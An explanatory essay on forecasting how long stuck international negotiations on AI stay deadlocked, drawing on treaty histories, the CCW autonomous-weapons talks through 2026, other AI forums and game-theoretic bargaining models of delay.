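# How Long Deadlocked International Negotiations on AI Are Likely to Stay Stuck

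## What does it mean for a negotiation to be stuck, and how can past cases help forecast its end?

In an international negotiation, governments exchange explicit proposals to settle matters on which their interests partly conflict and partly overlap. The strategist Fred Iklé, whose definition researchers still quote, wrote that parties make these proposals "ostensibly for the purpose of reaching agreement". The word "ostensibly" matters because a government may also attend talks to gather information or to please an audience at home. Some talks among many countries go for years without a decision. Several negotiations on artificial intelligence are now stuck in this way, including the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty body. Past cases can partly show how long such deadlocks usually last, because diplomats, party leaders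 and legislators have been getting stuck for a long time and have often left dated records of it.

*The politics of deadlocks* (2010), a chapter in a Cambridge volume on multilateral talks, defines a deadlock strictly, as a complete standstill in which nobody can proceed or act. The glossary entry *Stalemate* on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties, adds that no possible solution is in sight. Outsiders can hardly check whether talks meet this definition, because delegations hide how far they would go. Deadlocks are easier to count under a looser definition, as periods in which the parties keep negotiating, or keep the item on the agenda, without moving towards a decision. Under that definition, delegates may meet every year and adopt a report each time while still being deadlocked.

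According to *The politics of deadlocks*, an impasse can be rational for a party whose best alternative to an agreement is better than what the others are offering, so a deadlock does not show that anyone has made a mistake. That alternative, called the party's outside option, is what it can get by leaving the talks or pursuing its aim elsewhere. One way to use an outside option is a forum shift, which means moving the negotiation to another body with different members or a different voting rule.

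### Where a negotiation starts and ends

Treaties pass through several formal stages, and each gives a possible start or end date for a negotiation. The first is usually a mandate, a decision by a parent body such as the UN General Assembly that authorises negotiators to work on a named subject and often sets a deadline. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines the later stages. Adoption formally fixes the form and content of the text. Signature comes next, and if the treaty also requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state but does oblige it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's consent to be bound. Entry into force is when the treaty takes legal effect, commonly once a fixed number of states have consented. The gaps between stages can be long. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties dates from 1969 but entered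 into force in 1980, and its 1986 companion for international organisations had still not entered into force when the United Nations published the guide in 1999.

The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, shows how much the length of a negotiation depends on which dates are chosen. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly set up a working group on the subject in November 2004, and the group met nine times between 2006 and 2015. In June 2015 the Assembly decided to develop a binding treaty. A preparatory committee met in 2016 and 2017, and in December 2017 the Assembly decided to convene a full negotiating conference. The later dates come from *Summary report, 19–20 June 2023* (2023) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks. The conference opened its first substantive session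 on 4 September 2018. The pandemic halted in-person sessions between August 2019 and March 2022. In August 2022 delegates could not reach consensus and suspended their session. On 4 March 2023, after more than 36 hours of closed consultations, they had a text, which they adopted on 19 June.

Even then the treaty was not binding, because the terms the United Nations published when it opened for signature delayed its entry into force until 120 days after the sixtieth ratification. Mishra (2025), in *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold*, reported that ratifications by Morocco and Sierra Leone had taken the total past sixty in September 2025. Galvin, in *High Seas, Low Regulation*, dates the entry into force to 17 January 2026.

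Those dates yield nine durations for one treaty, in years:

| Start | To agreed text (March 2023) | To adoption (June 2023) | To entry into force (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group created (November 2004) | 18.3 | 18.6 | 21.2 |
| Decision to develop a treaty (June 2015) | 7.7 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| First negotiating session (September 2018) | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

All nine figures are correct, and the longest is nearly five times the shortest. Using the earliest start instead of the latest adds almost fourteen years, while using the latest end instead of the earliest adds about three. News reports like Mishra's describe nearly two decades of negotiation, but a researcher who counts from first session to adoption would record under five years for the same treaty. A duration therefore needs a stated start and end, and is close to useless for comparison without both.

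The start of a deadlock is even harder to date, because nobody announces it. In 2010, an observer could reasonably have called the high seas process stuck, since the working group had met three times in six years and had mostly exchanged views. A year later, the group agreed on the package of four topics that became the basic structure of the treaty.

Voting rules determine how many parties can hold up a text. A veto player is a party whose agreement is required for any decision to pass. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no party formally objects, so every delegation is a potential veto player. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because a government can dislike a text and still let it pass. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded an example in June 2023, when the Russian delegate listed objections to the High Seas Treaty and distanced Russia from the consensus but declined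 to demand a vote. Consensus is also optional at a treaty conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text unless the same majority chooses another rule.

### Three endings

Abandoned negotiations are harder to find in histories than successful ones, partly because governments have little reason to publicize them. One documented case is the attempt by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies, to agree on worldwide rules for foreign investment. Its members launched talks on 25 May 1995 and meant to conclude by May 1997, according to Canner's *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*. According to Jackson's report to the US Congress, which has the same title, opposition from campaign groups led ministers to postpone further discussion in April 1998, France withdrew in October, and on 3 December the OECD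 announced that all negotiation had ceased. The talks had lasted three and a half years. Without the announcement, they would have looked like they were on a long pause, as they did in the summer of 1998.

The remaining possibility is that the parties accept a weaker result and declare it a success. Governments that are under pressure to create something, but still disagree about whether they want it, may knowingly settle for an arrangement that cannot do its stated job. Political scientists call some of these arrangements face-saving institutions. The talks end with a text, but the governments still disagree.

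It can be difficult at the time to tell this ending from a real step forward. In July 2017 the preparatory committee for the High Seas Treaty adopted its report by consensus. The report had one list of possible treaty elements and another of disagreements, and noted that neither list reflected consensus. It might have been a polite way to end the talks, but it led to the conference that produced the treaty six years later.

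*Unfinished Business* (Faure, 2012), a collection of case studies on why talks fail, counts a set of sessions as a failure if governments convened it to reach agreement and it ended in continued disagreement. By that test, talks that produce a weak, nonbinding declaration have not failed. A stuck negotiation can therefore be far more likely to yield some text within five years than to yield binding rules, so forecasters have to specify which outcome they are predicting.

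### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued that forecasters neglect the more useful kind of evidence, which is how similar cases turned out. They called this distributional information, and called information about the case at hand singular. For a negotiation, singular information includes who objects, what they want and who might give way, while distributional information includes how similar negotiations ended. They found that people rely on singular information even when it is thin, and that one consequence is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take.

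People underestimate how long projects will take partly because they misjudge how small risks add up. A plan stays on schedule only if nothing goes wrong, and if ten independent obstacles each have a one in ten chance of arising, the chance of meeting at least one is about 65 percent. Kahneman and Tversky therefore advised forecasters to consider how long similar projects usually last, as well as what is distinctive about the one at hand.

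Later writers call this the outside view. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes it in three steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help forecast it, then establishes how their outcomes were distributed, and finally places the new case within that distribution. British transport officials adopted the method for large projects in 2004.

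Flyvbjerg illustrates it with a story of Kahneman's. Members of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel each estimated how long the work would take, and their answers ran from 18 to 30 months. The team's curriculum expert was then asked how long comparable teams had needed, and recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum. This is one anecdote, and the reference class came from one person's memory. Still, it fits treaty talks rather well, because they too can end without an agreement or produce one that changes little.

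The General Assembly's schedule for the high seas conference was also too short. Its December 2017 decision gave delegates until the first half of 2020, about two and a half years, and they took five and a half. The pandemic explains some of the overrun, but a forecaster using the outside view could have expected a delay without foreseeing the pandemic, because something usually delays negotiations like this.

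Kahneman and Tversky cautioned in 1977 that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically. Flyvbjerg cites later experiments that support it. In one, new college students expected on average to outperform 84 percent of their peers. Students who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores gave ratings 20 percent lower, which were more accurate but still too high.

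The harder problem is choosing the reference class. A broad class gives many cases that may have little in common with the new one, and a narrow class gives close matches but too few of them. Kahneman and Tversky advised settling on an estimate between the class average and one's impression of the particular case, and staying nearer the average the less predictable the outcome. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes with no precedent, and that reference classes are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies. That objection is weaker for negotiations on AI than it may seem, because the forecast is about how long governments take to agree, and there is a long record of that even though the technology is new.

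### Reading a record of past cases

Suppose ten negotiations open on the same day. Two end after one year, two after two years, one after three years and one after four years, all six with an agreement. A seventh ends after seven years, when the parties abandon it. Three are still open after ten years, when the records stop.

The survival curve is the share of negotiations still unresolved after a given time. If abandonment counts as a resolution, the share here is 80 percent after one year, 60 percent after two, 40 percent after four and 30 percent from the seventh year on. The hazard is the chance, per unit of time, that a negotiation still open will end. Eight negotiations were open after the first year and two ended at the close of the second, so the hazard for that year was one in four. In the last three years it was zero.

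These two quantities matter because a forecast for a stuck negotiation must account for how long it has already lasted. In this invented world, a new negotiation has a 60 percent chance of ending within four years, but one that has already lasted four years has only a 25 percent chance of ending in the next six. The hazard may fall because the easy cases ended early, rather than because positions harden over time.

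The three open talks are unfinished cases. They had no result when the data end, so only their minimum duration is known (statisticians call them right-censored). A list of signed treaties leaves them out, along with the abandoned talk. The six talks on such a list lasted a little over two years on average, while the average across all ten is at least five. This distortion is called the selection effect, and it arises when a dataset holds only the negotiations that succeeded. It is common because most studies of international negotiation examine successful talks, as the description of Faure's book points out. That book instead collects seven failures, which help to explain why talks collapse but can't be used to estimate the rate at which they do.

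### Why treaties, cabinets and legislatures

Treaty negotiations are the obvious reference class for international talks on AI, but their starting dates are vague and their failures often go unrecorded. Two kinds of domestic bargaining have better records. In parliamentary systems, when no party has a majority, parties bargain over who will govern together, and the bargaining period is counted from election day or the previous government's fall until new ministers take office. In legislatures, parties or chambers bargain over bills, and the official record shows when each bill was introduced and whether it passed. In all three settings, several parties must agree, and any of them may prefer waiting to conceding.

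Cabinet negotiations, legislative deadlocks and treaty talks differ in what happens if nobody agrees. A country without a new cabinet usually keeps its old ministers as caretakers with limited powers, which most parties find uncomfortable, and if bargaining fails for good, a new election can be called. When a legislature is deadlocked, existing law normally stays in place. Budgets are the main exception, since money can run out, and in any case the next election changes some of the legislators. When treaty talks fail, things continue as before. There is no caretaker government to make delay uncomfortable, no election replaces all the delegations at once, and a state that dislikes the text can stay out of the treaty.

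By that reasoning, cabinet deadlocks should be the shortest of the three and treaty deadlocks the longest. The AI talks resemble treaty talks in this respect, so a forecast based mainly on cabinet cases, which are plentiful and well dated, would probably underestimate how long the AI talks will stay stuck.

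## Which international talks on AI are stuck, and since when?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the only forum on AI in which some states have spent years asking for binding rules while others refused. Its parties have had autonomous weapons on their agenda since 2013. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the United Nations, the channel on AI risk that the United States and China opened in 2024, and the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 are not stuck in this way, because governments did not set them up to write binding agreements. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, did take on that task, and its negotiators finished a treaty on AI in about eighteen months.

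| Forum | Start | Members | How it decides | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | November 2013, first mandate | 128 states | Consensus | Mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, November 2026 | Drafting in 2027 and 2028 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025, founding resolution | All UN members | Makes no decisions; its co-chairs write a summary | Scientific panel appointed, February 2026 | New York session, 2027 |
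| US–China channel on AI | May 2024, first meeting | 2 states | Both must agree | No joint text from the first meeting | The first meeting set no date |
| AI summits | November 2023, first summit | Whoever the host invites | Each government signs or declines | Voluntary declarations | Geneva summit, 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Autumn 2022, first draft | 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states | Two thirds of votes cast by ministers | Treaty adopted, May 2024 | Takes effect after five ratifications |

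### Autonomous weapons before 2026

The CCW, which states adopted in 1980, is a framework convention with general provisions. The actual bans and limits are in its five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. The newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The CCW had therefore gone a decade without a new protocol when it took up autonomous weapons, so a forecaster could have doubted from the start that these talks would produce one.

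The legal news service Jurist uses a UN definition of an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked their chair to convene informal expert talks on such weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and reported back each time. The parties take stock and set new work at review conferences about every five years. At the Fifth Review Conference, in December 2016, they replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, any party can join the group, and government delegations do the talking.

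In 2019 the group completed its first concrete product, a list of eleven guiding principles. One of them affirms that international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Accepting that principle required no concessions, because the law already applied.

The first recorded refusal to negotiate new rules on killer robots came at the Sixth Review Conference, which closed on 17 December 2021 without agreeing to begin negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for an "ambitious plan" on new rules, and most countries wanted a treaty. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch blamed major military powers for the outcome in *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021). Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) cites sources who said Russia, India and the United States were among the doubters.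 The United States had previously argued that such weapons could have benefits, such as greater precision. The Swiss disarmament ambassador, Felix Baumann, warned that at this rate the technology "risks overtaking our deliberations".

In November 2023 the parties gave the expert group a new mandate, reprinted in a United Nations (2025) document, to "consider and formulate" the elements of a possible instrument by consensus. The mandate left open what kind of instrument that would be. Both sides could accept this because supporters of a treaty could work on text resembling draft articles, while opponents conceded nothing about whether a treaty would follow.

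Two years later the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate, adopted a report and set the dates for 2026, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. Taken alone, that meeting fits the looser definition of a deadlock very well. But the expert group's text of elements grew during these years, and a growing number of states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of it.

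The group's mandate ran out in 2026, the year by which Guterres wanted a binding agreement. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that in March the group's chair called for urgent progress and already expected governments to miss that deadline. On 4 September, the last day of the group's final session, American and Russian opposition made diplomats doubt that the talks would reach an agreed outcome, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The group still adopted its report by consensus that day, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of its chair's later remarks to a preparatory meeting. Løvold, who covered the talks from Geneva, calls the report heavily watered down.

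### When the deadlock began

The deadlock over autonomous weapons has three plausible starting points. The time to the end of the Seventh Review Conference on 21 November 2026 is 13.0 years from the first mandate, which put autonomous weapons on the agenda in November 2013, 9.9 years from the decision to create the expert group in December 2016, and 4.9 years from the refusal of December 2021.

December 2021 is the best date for the start of the deadlock, because most countries present then wanted to open negotiations and the conference could not agree to do so. A deadlock needs a decision that the parties are failing to reach, and until 2016 the experts' only job was to discuss. Counting from the first unmet demand would give a longer deadlock, since a few states, including Pakistan, had called for a ban as early as 2013, but almost any subject would then count as deadlocked from the day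 it was raised.

The longer figure is still useful for comparisons, because histories of treaties often count from the first mandate, as news reports did with the High Seas Treaty. A forecaster comparing against such a history should use 13.0 years rather than 4.9.

### How many states want a treaty

Counts of supportive states rose quickly before the conference, but the people doing the counting were not always counting the same thing.

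| When | Count | What the states did |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 42 | Said they were ready to negotiate |
| December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Voted on a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons |
| August 2026 | More than 70, of which 66 were CCW parties | Said they were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Voted on a call for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |
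| Mid-November 2026 | 98 | Supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one |

The counts of 42, more than 70 and 98 states come from groups that want a treaty. Reaching Critical Will reported the first, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported the second. The coalition announced its latest total, 98, halfway through the conference in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Part of the increase from 70 to 98 may reflect a looser test, since Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument.

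The UN votes are much larger but show less, because the General Assembly's 193 members include many states that have never joined the CCW, and a vote for "an instrument" leaves open whether it would bind anyone. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed with six votes against. In the October 2026 vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly, the five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, Løvold reported.

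Still, the campaigners' figure allows a rough test of how much the voting rule matters. The CCW has 128 parties. If all 98 states are parties and would vote for a binding text, they make up 77 percent of the membership, more than the two thirds that can adopt a text at an ordinary treaty conference. Being "open to" negotiations is weaker than voting for the result, so the real margin would be thinner. But the CCW decides by consensus, not by vote, so the same two objectors could block a text whether 42 or 98 states supported it.

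### The Seventh Review Conference

Two proposals were circulating before delegates arrived in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Løvold reported that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

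The first dispute was over when and how observers could speak. On 12 and 13 November, two smaller annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas (Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Russia had refused to approve the agendas unless observer organisations spoke only in a single slot at the end of the day and avoided politics. If any state complained that an observer had broken these terms, the whole slot would end. Russia's target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland, which held the EU's rotating presidency, said the terms amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to them, so the two main opponents of a treaty did not act together on everything.

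Many international bodies would have settled such a dispute by majority vote, but in the CCW a single state can block procedural decisions as easily as substantive ones. In an article that Løvold quotes, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argued that consensus there has turned "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

The same dispute disrupted the opening of the review conference on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Once delegates began discussing the substance, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported finishing within one year. On Tuesday Pakistan said the conference faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

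*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. By Thursday evening, all the important parts of the draft mandate were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. The draft included "consider and formulate", the verbs used in the 2023 mandate, as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as a possible substitute for "protocol". Other wording suggested that the eventual text would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". The United States proposed a five-year process that would lead to a nonbinding text.

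A new draft shown in the closed meeting on Friday afternoon proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Few people in the room seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Delegates said quietly that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow permitting "negotiations" of any kind.

The conference ran into the night on its scheduled last day. The states that wanted a treaty repeatedly made concessions to get Russia and the United States to agree. They first dropped "framework" and asked for a plain protocol. Then they accepted an instrument with binding and nonbinding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and later gave up that presumption. At around two in the morning, the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and nothing in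 the draft required the result to be binding.

Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". "Negotiate" was then replaced with "elaborate", and the other phrase was removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to do it. According to Jurist, the group will then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework.

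Løvold's account calls for some caution because he publishes through Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The last night's talks were also closed, so parts of his account rest on what delegates said in corridors. But news agencies reported the same outcome and named the same main opponents. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), for instance, describes a watered-down agreement after opposition from big arms producers like the United States and Russia.

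### Two readings of the result

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It defended the compromise by saying that the consensus rule had put an immediate treaty mandate out of reach. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

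Campaigners thought the conference had achieved very little. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Red Cross has no stake in a rival forum, and its main concern is international humanitarian law, which the United States and Russia say is already sufficient.

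The case for progress is that the expert group, which under its 2023 mandate had to formulate "elements of an instrument", now has to produce the instrument itself by a fixed date. The CCW also has an encouraging precedent for a vague mandate leading to a binding agreement. In December 2002 the parties told their experts to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war without settling whether it would be binding, and eleven months later they adopted it as a binding protocol.

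But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because the 2002 mandate included the word "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept throughout the night of 20 November. Russia and the United States also objected to the substance of new binding rules throughout 2026, and both the drafting in 2027 and the choice of legal form in 2028 will require consensus. A state that refused to accept a promise of prohibitions has no obvious reason to accept the prohibitions themselves two years later, unless something changes outside the talks.

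For forecasting purposes, the conference ended only part of the deadlock. On 21 November 2026, the parties settled the question, open for years, of whether the CCW would draft any text on autonomous weapons. They remain deadlocked over whether that text will bind anyone, and the earliest scheduled point at which this could be settled is the end of 2028.

Some supporters no longer want to wait for the CCW. The secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process outside it, as states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

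### Dialogues and summits

The negotiation that set up the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has ended. In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement in which they promised to create both the dialogue and a scientific panel on AI. They then negotiated the terms, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote eleven months later, on 26 August 2025. The resolution scheduled a first session in Geneva for July 2026 and a second in New York for 2027. In late 2026 the dialogue is between its two scheduled sessions.

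Delegates at the dialogue exchange views, and the co-chairs write a summary. The summary doesn't need the delegates' agreement, so nobody can block it. The dialogue can't be deadlocked in the sense used here, because the parties have no decision to reach. It would become a case for forecasting if the General Assembly gave it a text to negotiate.

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In the CCW, the American objection would have stopped the appointments. The stakes were also lower, since the panel cannot oblige governments to act.

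The US–China talks are harder to classify because private meetings between two governments leave little on the record. Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. They issued separate accounts afterwards and announced neither a joint text nor a date for another round. At a leaders' meeting that November, presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a political statement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed quickly, perhaps because neither side wanted to let AI make that decision anyway.

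The channel on AI that the United States and China set up in 2024 was for discussion, with no draft text to accept or reject. Later contacts on AI between the two governments count as a negotiation only if they are working towards a text, and a forecaster can start measuring its length only from the day they say they are. Only two states can veto an agreement in these talks, which is an advantage over the multilateral talks in Geneva, but those two states have the strongest AI industries.

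The AI summits do produce joint statements. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the first declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, but about sixty others signed it. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than eighty countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

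The AI summit series cannot deadlock, because a government that dislikes a declaration can decline to sign it and the others will publish it anyway. This is true even of Paris, the summit that looks most like a failure. Hosts can always get a declaration if they accept weak enough text or fewer signatures. The commitments are voluntary, so a forecast that counted them as agreements would put the success rate of AI diplomacy at close to 100 percent.

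### How the Council of Europe finished in eighteen months

The Council of Europe's convention, which is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, shows that governments can negotiate binding rules on the technology quickly. Negotiators took up a first draft in autumn 2022 and agreed the text about eighteen months later, on 14 March 2024. Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature that September. As with the High Seas Treaty, the process took longer if preparatory work is counted. In autumn 2019, a preparatory committee began studying whether such a treaty was feasible, about four years and eight months before adoption. By either measure, the process was much faster than the CCW talks.

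The membership made agreement easier. The 46 member states negotiated alongside the European Union and eleven others, including the United States, Japan and Canada. China had no seat, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia over the invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, months before drafting started. No single government could block adoption either, since ministers can adopt a convention with two thirds of the votes cast. The United States had no vote on adoption, but it had influence because the Europeans wanted it to sign.

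The negotiators also made substantial concessions. Their hardest dispute was over private companies, which build most AI systems. The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but for other companies each government may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. A government that prefers voluntary standards can argue that these qualify. Supporters of a strong treaty had wanted a single rule for the public and private sectors.

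Governments promised only to assess whether a ban or moratorium on particular uses of AI is needed. They do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. It does not cover national defence.

That last exclusion limits how much we can infer about Geneva from the eighteen months. The founding resolution of the UN dialogue also confines it to non-military uses of AI. Setting military uses aside made agreement easier in both cases, but the CCW can't do this because it deals only with weapons. The convention is a good precedent for future talks on civilian AI among like-minded states, especially where no single state has a veto, but a poor guide to how long Russia and the United States can hold up rules on autonomous weapons.

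## Why do negotiators delay an agreement that would benefit them all?

When an agreement would benefit every party, delay leaves them all worse off than settling today on the terms they would eventually reach. Economists therefore find delay harder to explain than agreement. Their explanations differ on points that matter for forecasting, such as whether a deadlock becomes less likely to end the longer it lasts, and whether extra parties, vetoes and outside options prolong it.

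### A benchmark without delay

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. The other party accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. In the simplest version, both are equally impatient, so a share that arrives one round later is worth only d times as much, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Each party knows everything about the other, including how impatient it is.

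Let x be the share that a proposer can secure. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and secures x then, which is worth dx now. The proposer therefore offers dx, the least the responder will accept, and keeps 1 − dx. This remainder must equal x, so x = 1/(1+d). If d is 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 percent and the responder 47. They agree in the first round, because the 53 percent that the responder could get by refusing is worth only 47 percent now.

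Rational, fully informed negotiators can still delay a deal. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a model in which each round of bargaining costs both sides the same fixed amount. If that amount is no more than a third of the total they are dividing, some equilibria (sets of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone) involve refused offers and delay. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, fully informed parties can also delay when their payoffs before a deal depend on how both behave, as they would for two countries that set tariffs on each other while they talk.

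Still, Rubinstein's game is the natural benchmark. Most explanations of delay change one of its assumptions, and it helps to know which one.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

In Rubinstein's model, the parties can propose any split. In what game theorists call a war of attrition, only two deals are possible, one better for each side, and the talks continue until one side concedes. The political scientist James Fearon used this model for international talks in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), and governments often do seem to wait for each other to move. In principle they could split the difference, but leaders make few new offers because each one may require a minister to win over several departments and interest groups at home.

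Suppose each side loses 1 for every year it waits, and winning is worth 10 more than conceding. Neither side knows exactly when the other will quit. For each side to be willing either to concede now or to hold out a little longer, the two choices must be equally good for it. Holding out loses 1 a year but gains 10 if the other side concedes, so the choices are equal when the other side concedes at a rate of 0.1 a year. This is true for both sides, and the talks end as soon as either concedes, so the rate at which the deadlock ends (the hazard) is 0.2 a year. The expected deadlock is therefore 1/0.2, or five years.

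About 37 percent of such stalls would still be unresolved after five years, and 14 percent after ten. The chance of a stall ending in the next year is the same however long it has lasted, so one that has already lasted ten years should last another five on average. Each side expects to lose 5 by waiting, which cancels out the expected gain from an even chance of winning 10.

Five years is the longest average delay in any equilibrium of this game, because in the others one side has some chance of conceding at the very start. The model also implies that the side that suffers more from delay is more likely to win, which is hard to believe. If one side loses 2 a year by waiting instead of 1, its opponent has to concede at a rate of 0.2 a year to keep it indifferent between waiting and conceding. The first side's own rate stays at 0.1, so it wins two times out of three. In the model's favour,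 Fearon notes that in statistical studies of labour strikes, wars of attrition tend to fit better than models with a continuous flow of offers.

### Deals that last are worth a longer fight

In real negotiations, the benefits at stake usually continue for as long as the agreement lasts. Many scholars had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other far into the future, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon agreed that this expectation helps states keep agreements, but argued that it also makes agreements harder to reach.

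In the example above, suppose the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one. If leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, that difference is worth 1/0.1 today, which is the prize of 10. If they discount it by only 5 percent, the prize is 20 and the expected stall doubles to ten years. Patient governments that expect a treaty to last therefore have more to gain from holding out for the better deal and lose less by waiting.

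Parties settle sooner when they lose more by having no agreement. In Fearon's example, the worse deal is worth 5 a year more than no deal, the better one is worth 6 more, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The parties then settle within a year about 63 percent of the time, even in the least efficient equilibrium. So a long stall requires a dispute over terms that is large relative to what everyone loses by waiting.

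If the gains from cooperation will last only a fixed time, less is at stake and the talks should be shorter, which is an argument for treaties that expire. Fearon contrasts central banks, which quickly agree on joint action to steady a currency, with Russia and Japan, whose dispute over the Kuril Islands has gone on for decades. Fearon did not present this broad comparison as a test, because a government's patience is hard to measure.

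His main historical case is the arms race of the 1950s. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He therefore advised against giving up American bargaining power for little in return. The arms race was expensive for the United States too, but Dulles expected the Soviet Union to give in first.

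### Hidden costs

In practice a government knows roughly how much delay hurts it but can only guess how much it hurts the others. Fearon's second model adds this uncertainty. The prize is still 10, but each side now loses between 1 and 2 a year by waiting, with every value equally likely, and only that side knows its own figure. A side that loses 2 a year concedes at once, one that loses 1.5 concedes after about four years, and one that loses 1.1 holds out for about seventeen. Any delegation can say that delay does not hurt it, but waiting is more convincing because a delegation that is telling the truth loses less by it. Unlike in the simpler game, the side that suffers less from delay wins.

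Each side's rate of conceding now starts at 0.2 a year and falls towards 0.1, so the rate at which the talks end falls from 0.4 a year towards 0.2. The talks end when the less patient side quits, which takes about three years on average, or (1 − ln 2)/r for a discount rate r. Fearon's formula, (ln 8 − 1)/r, gives nearly eleven years because it measures the average time at which the more patient side would quit.

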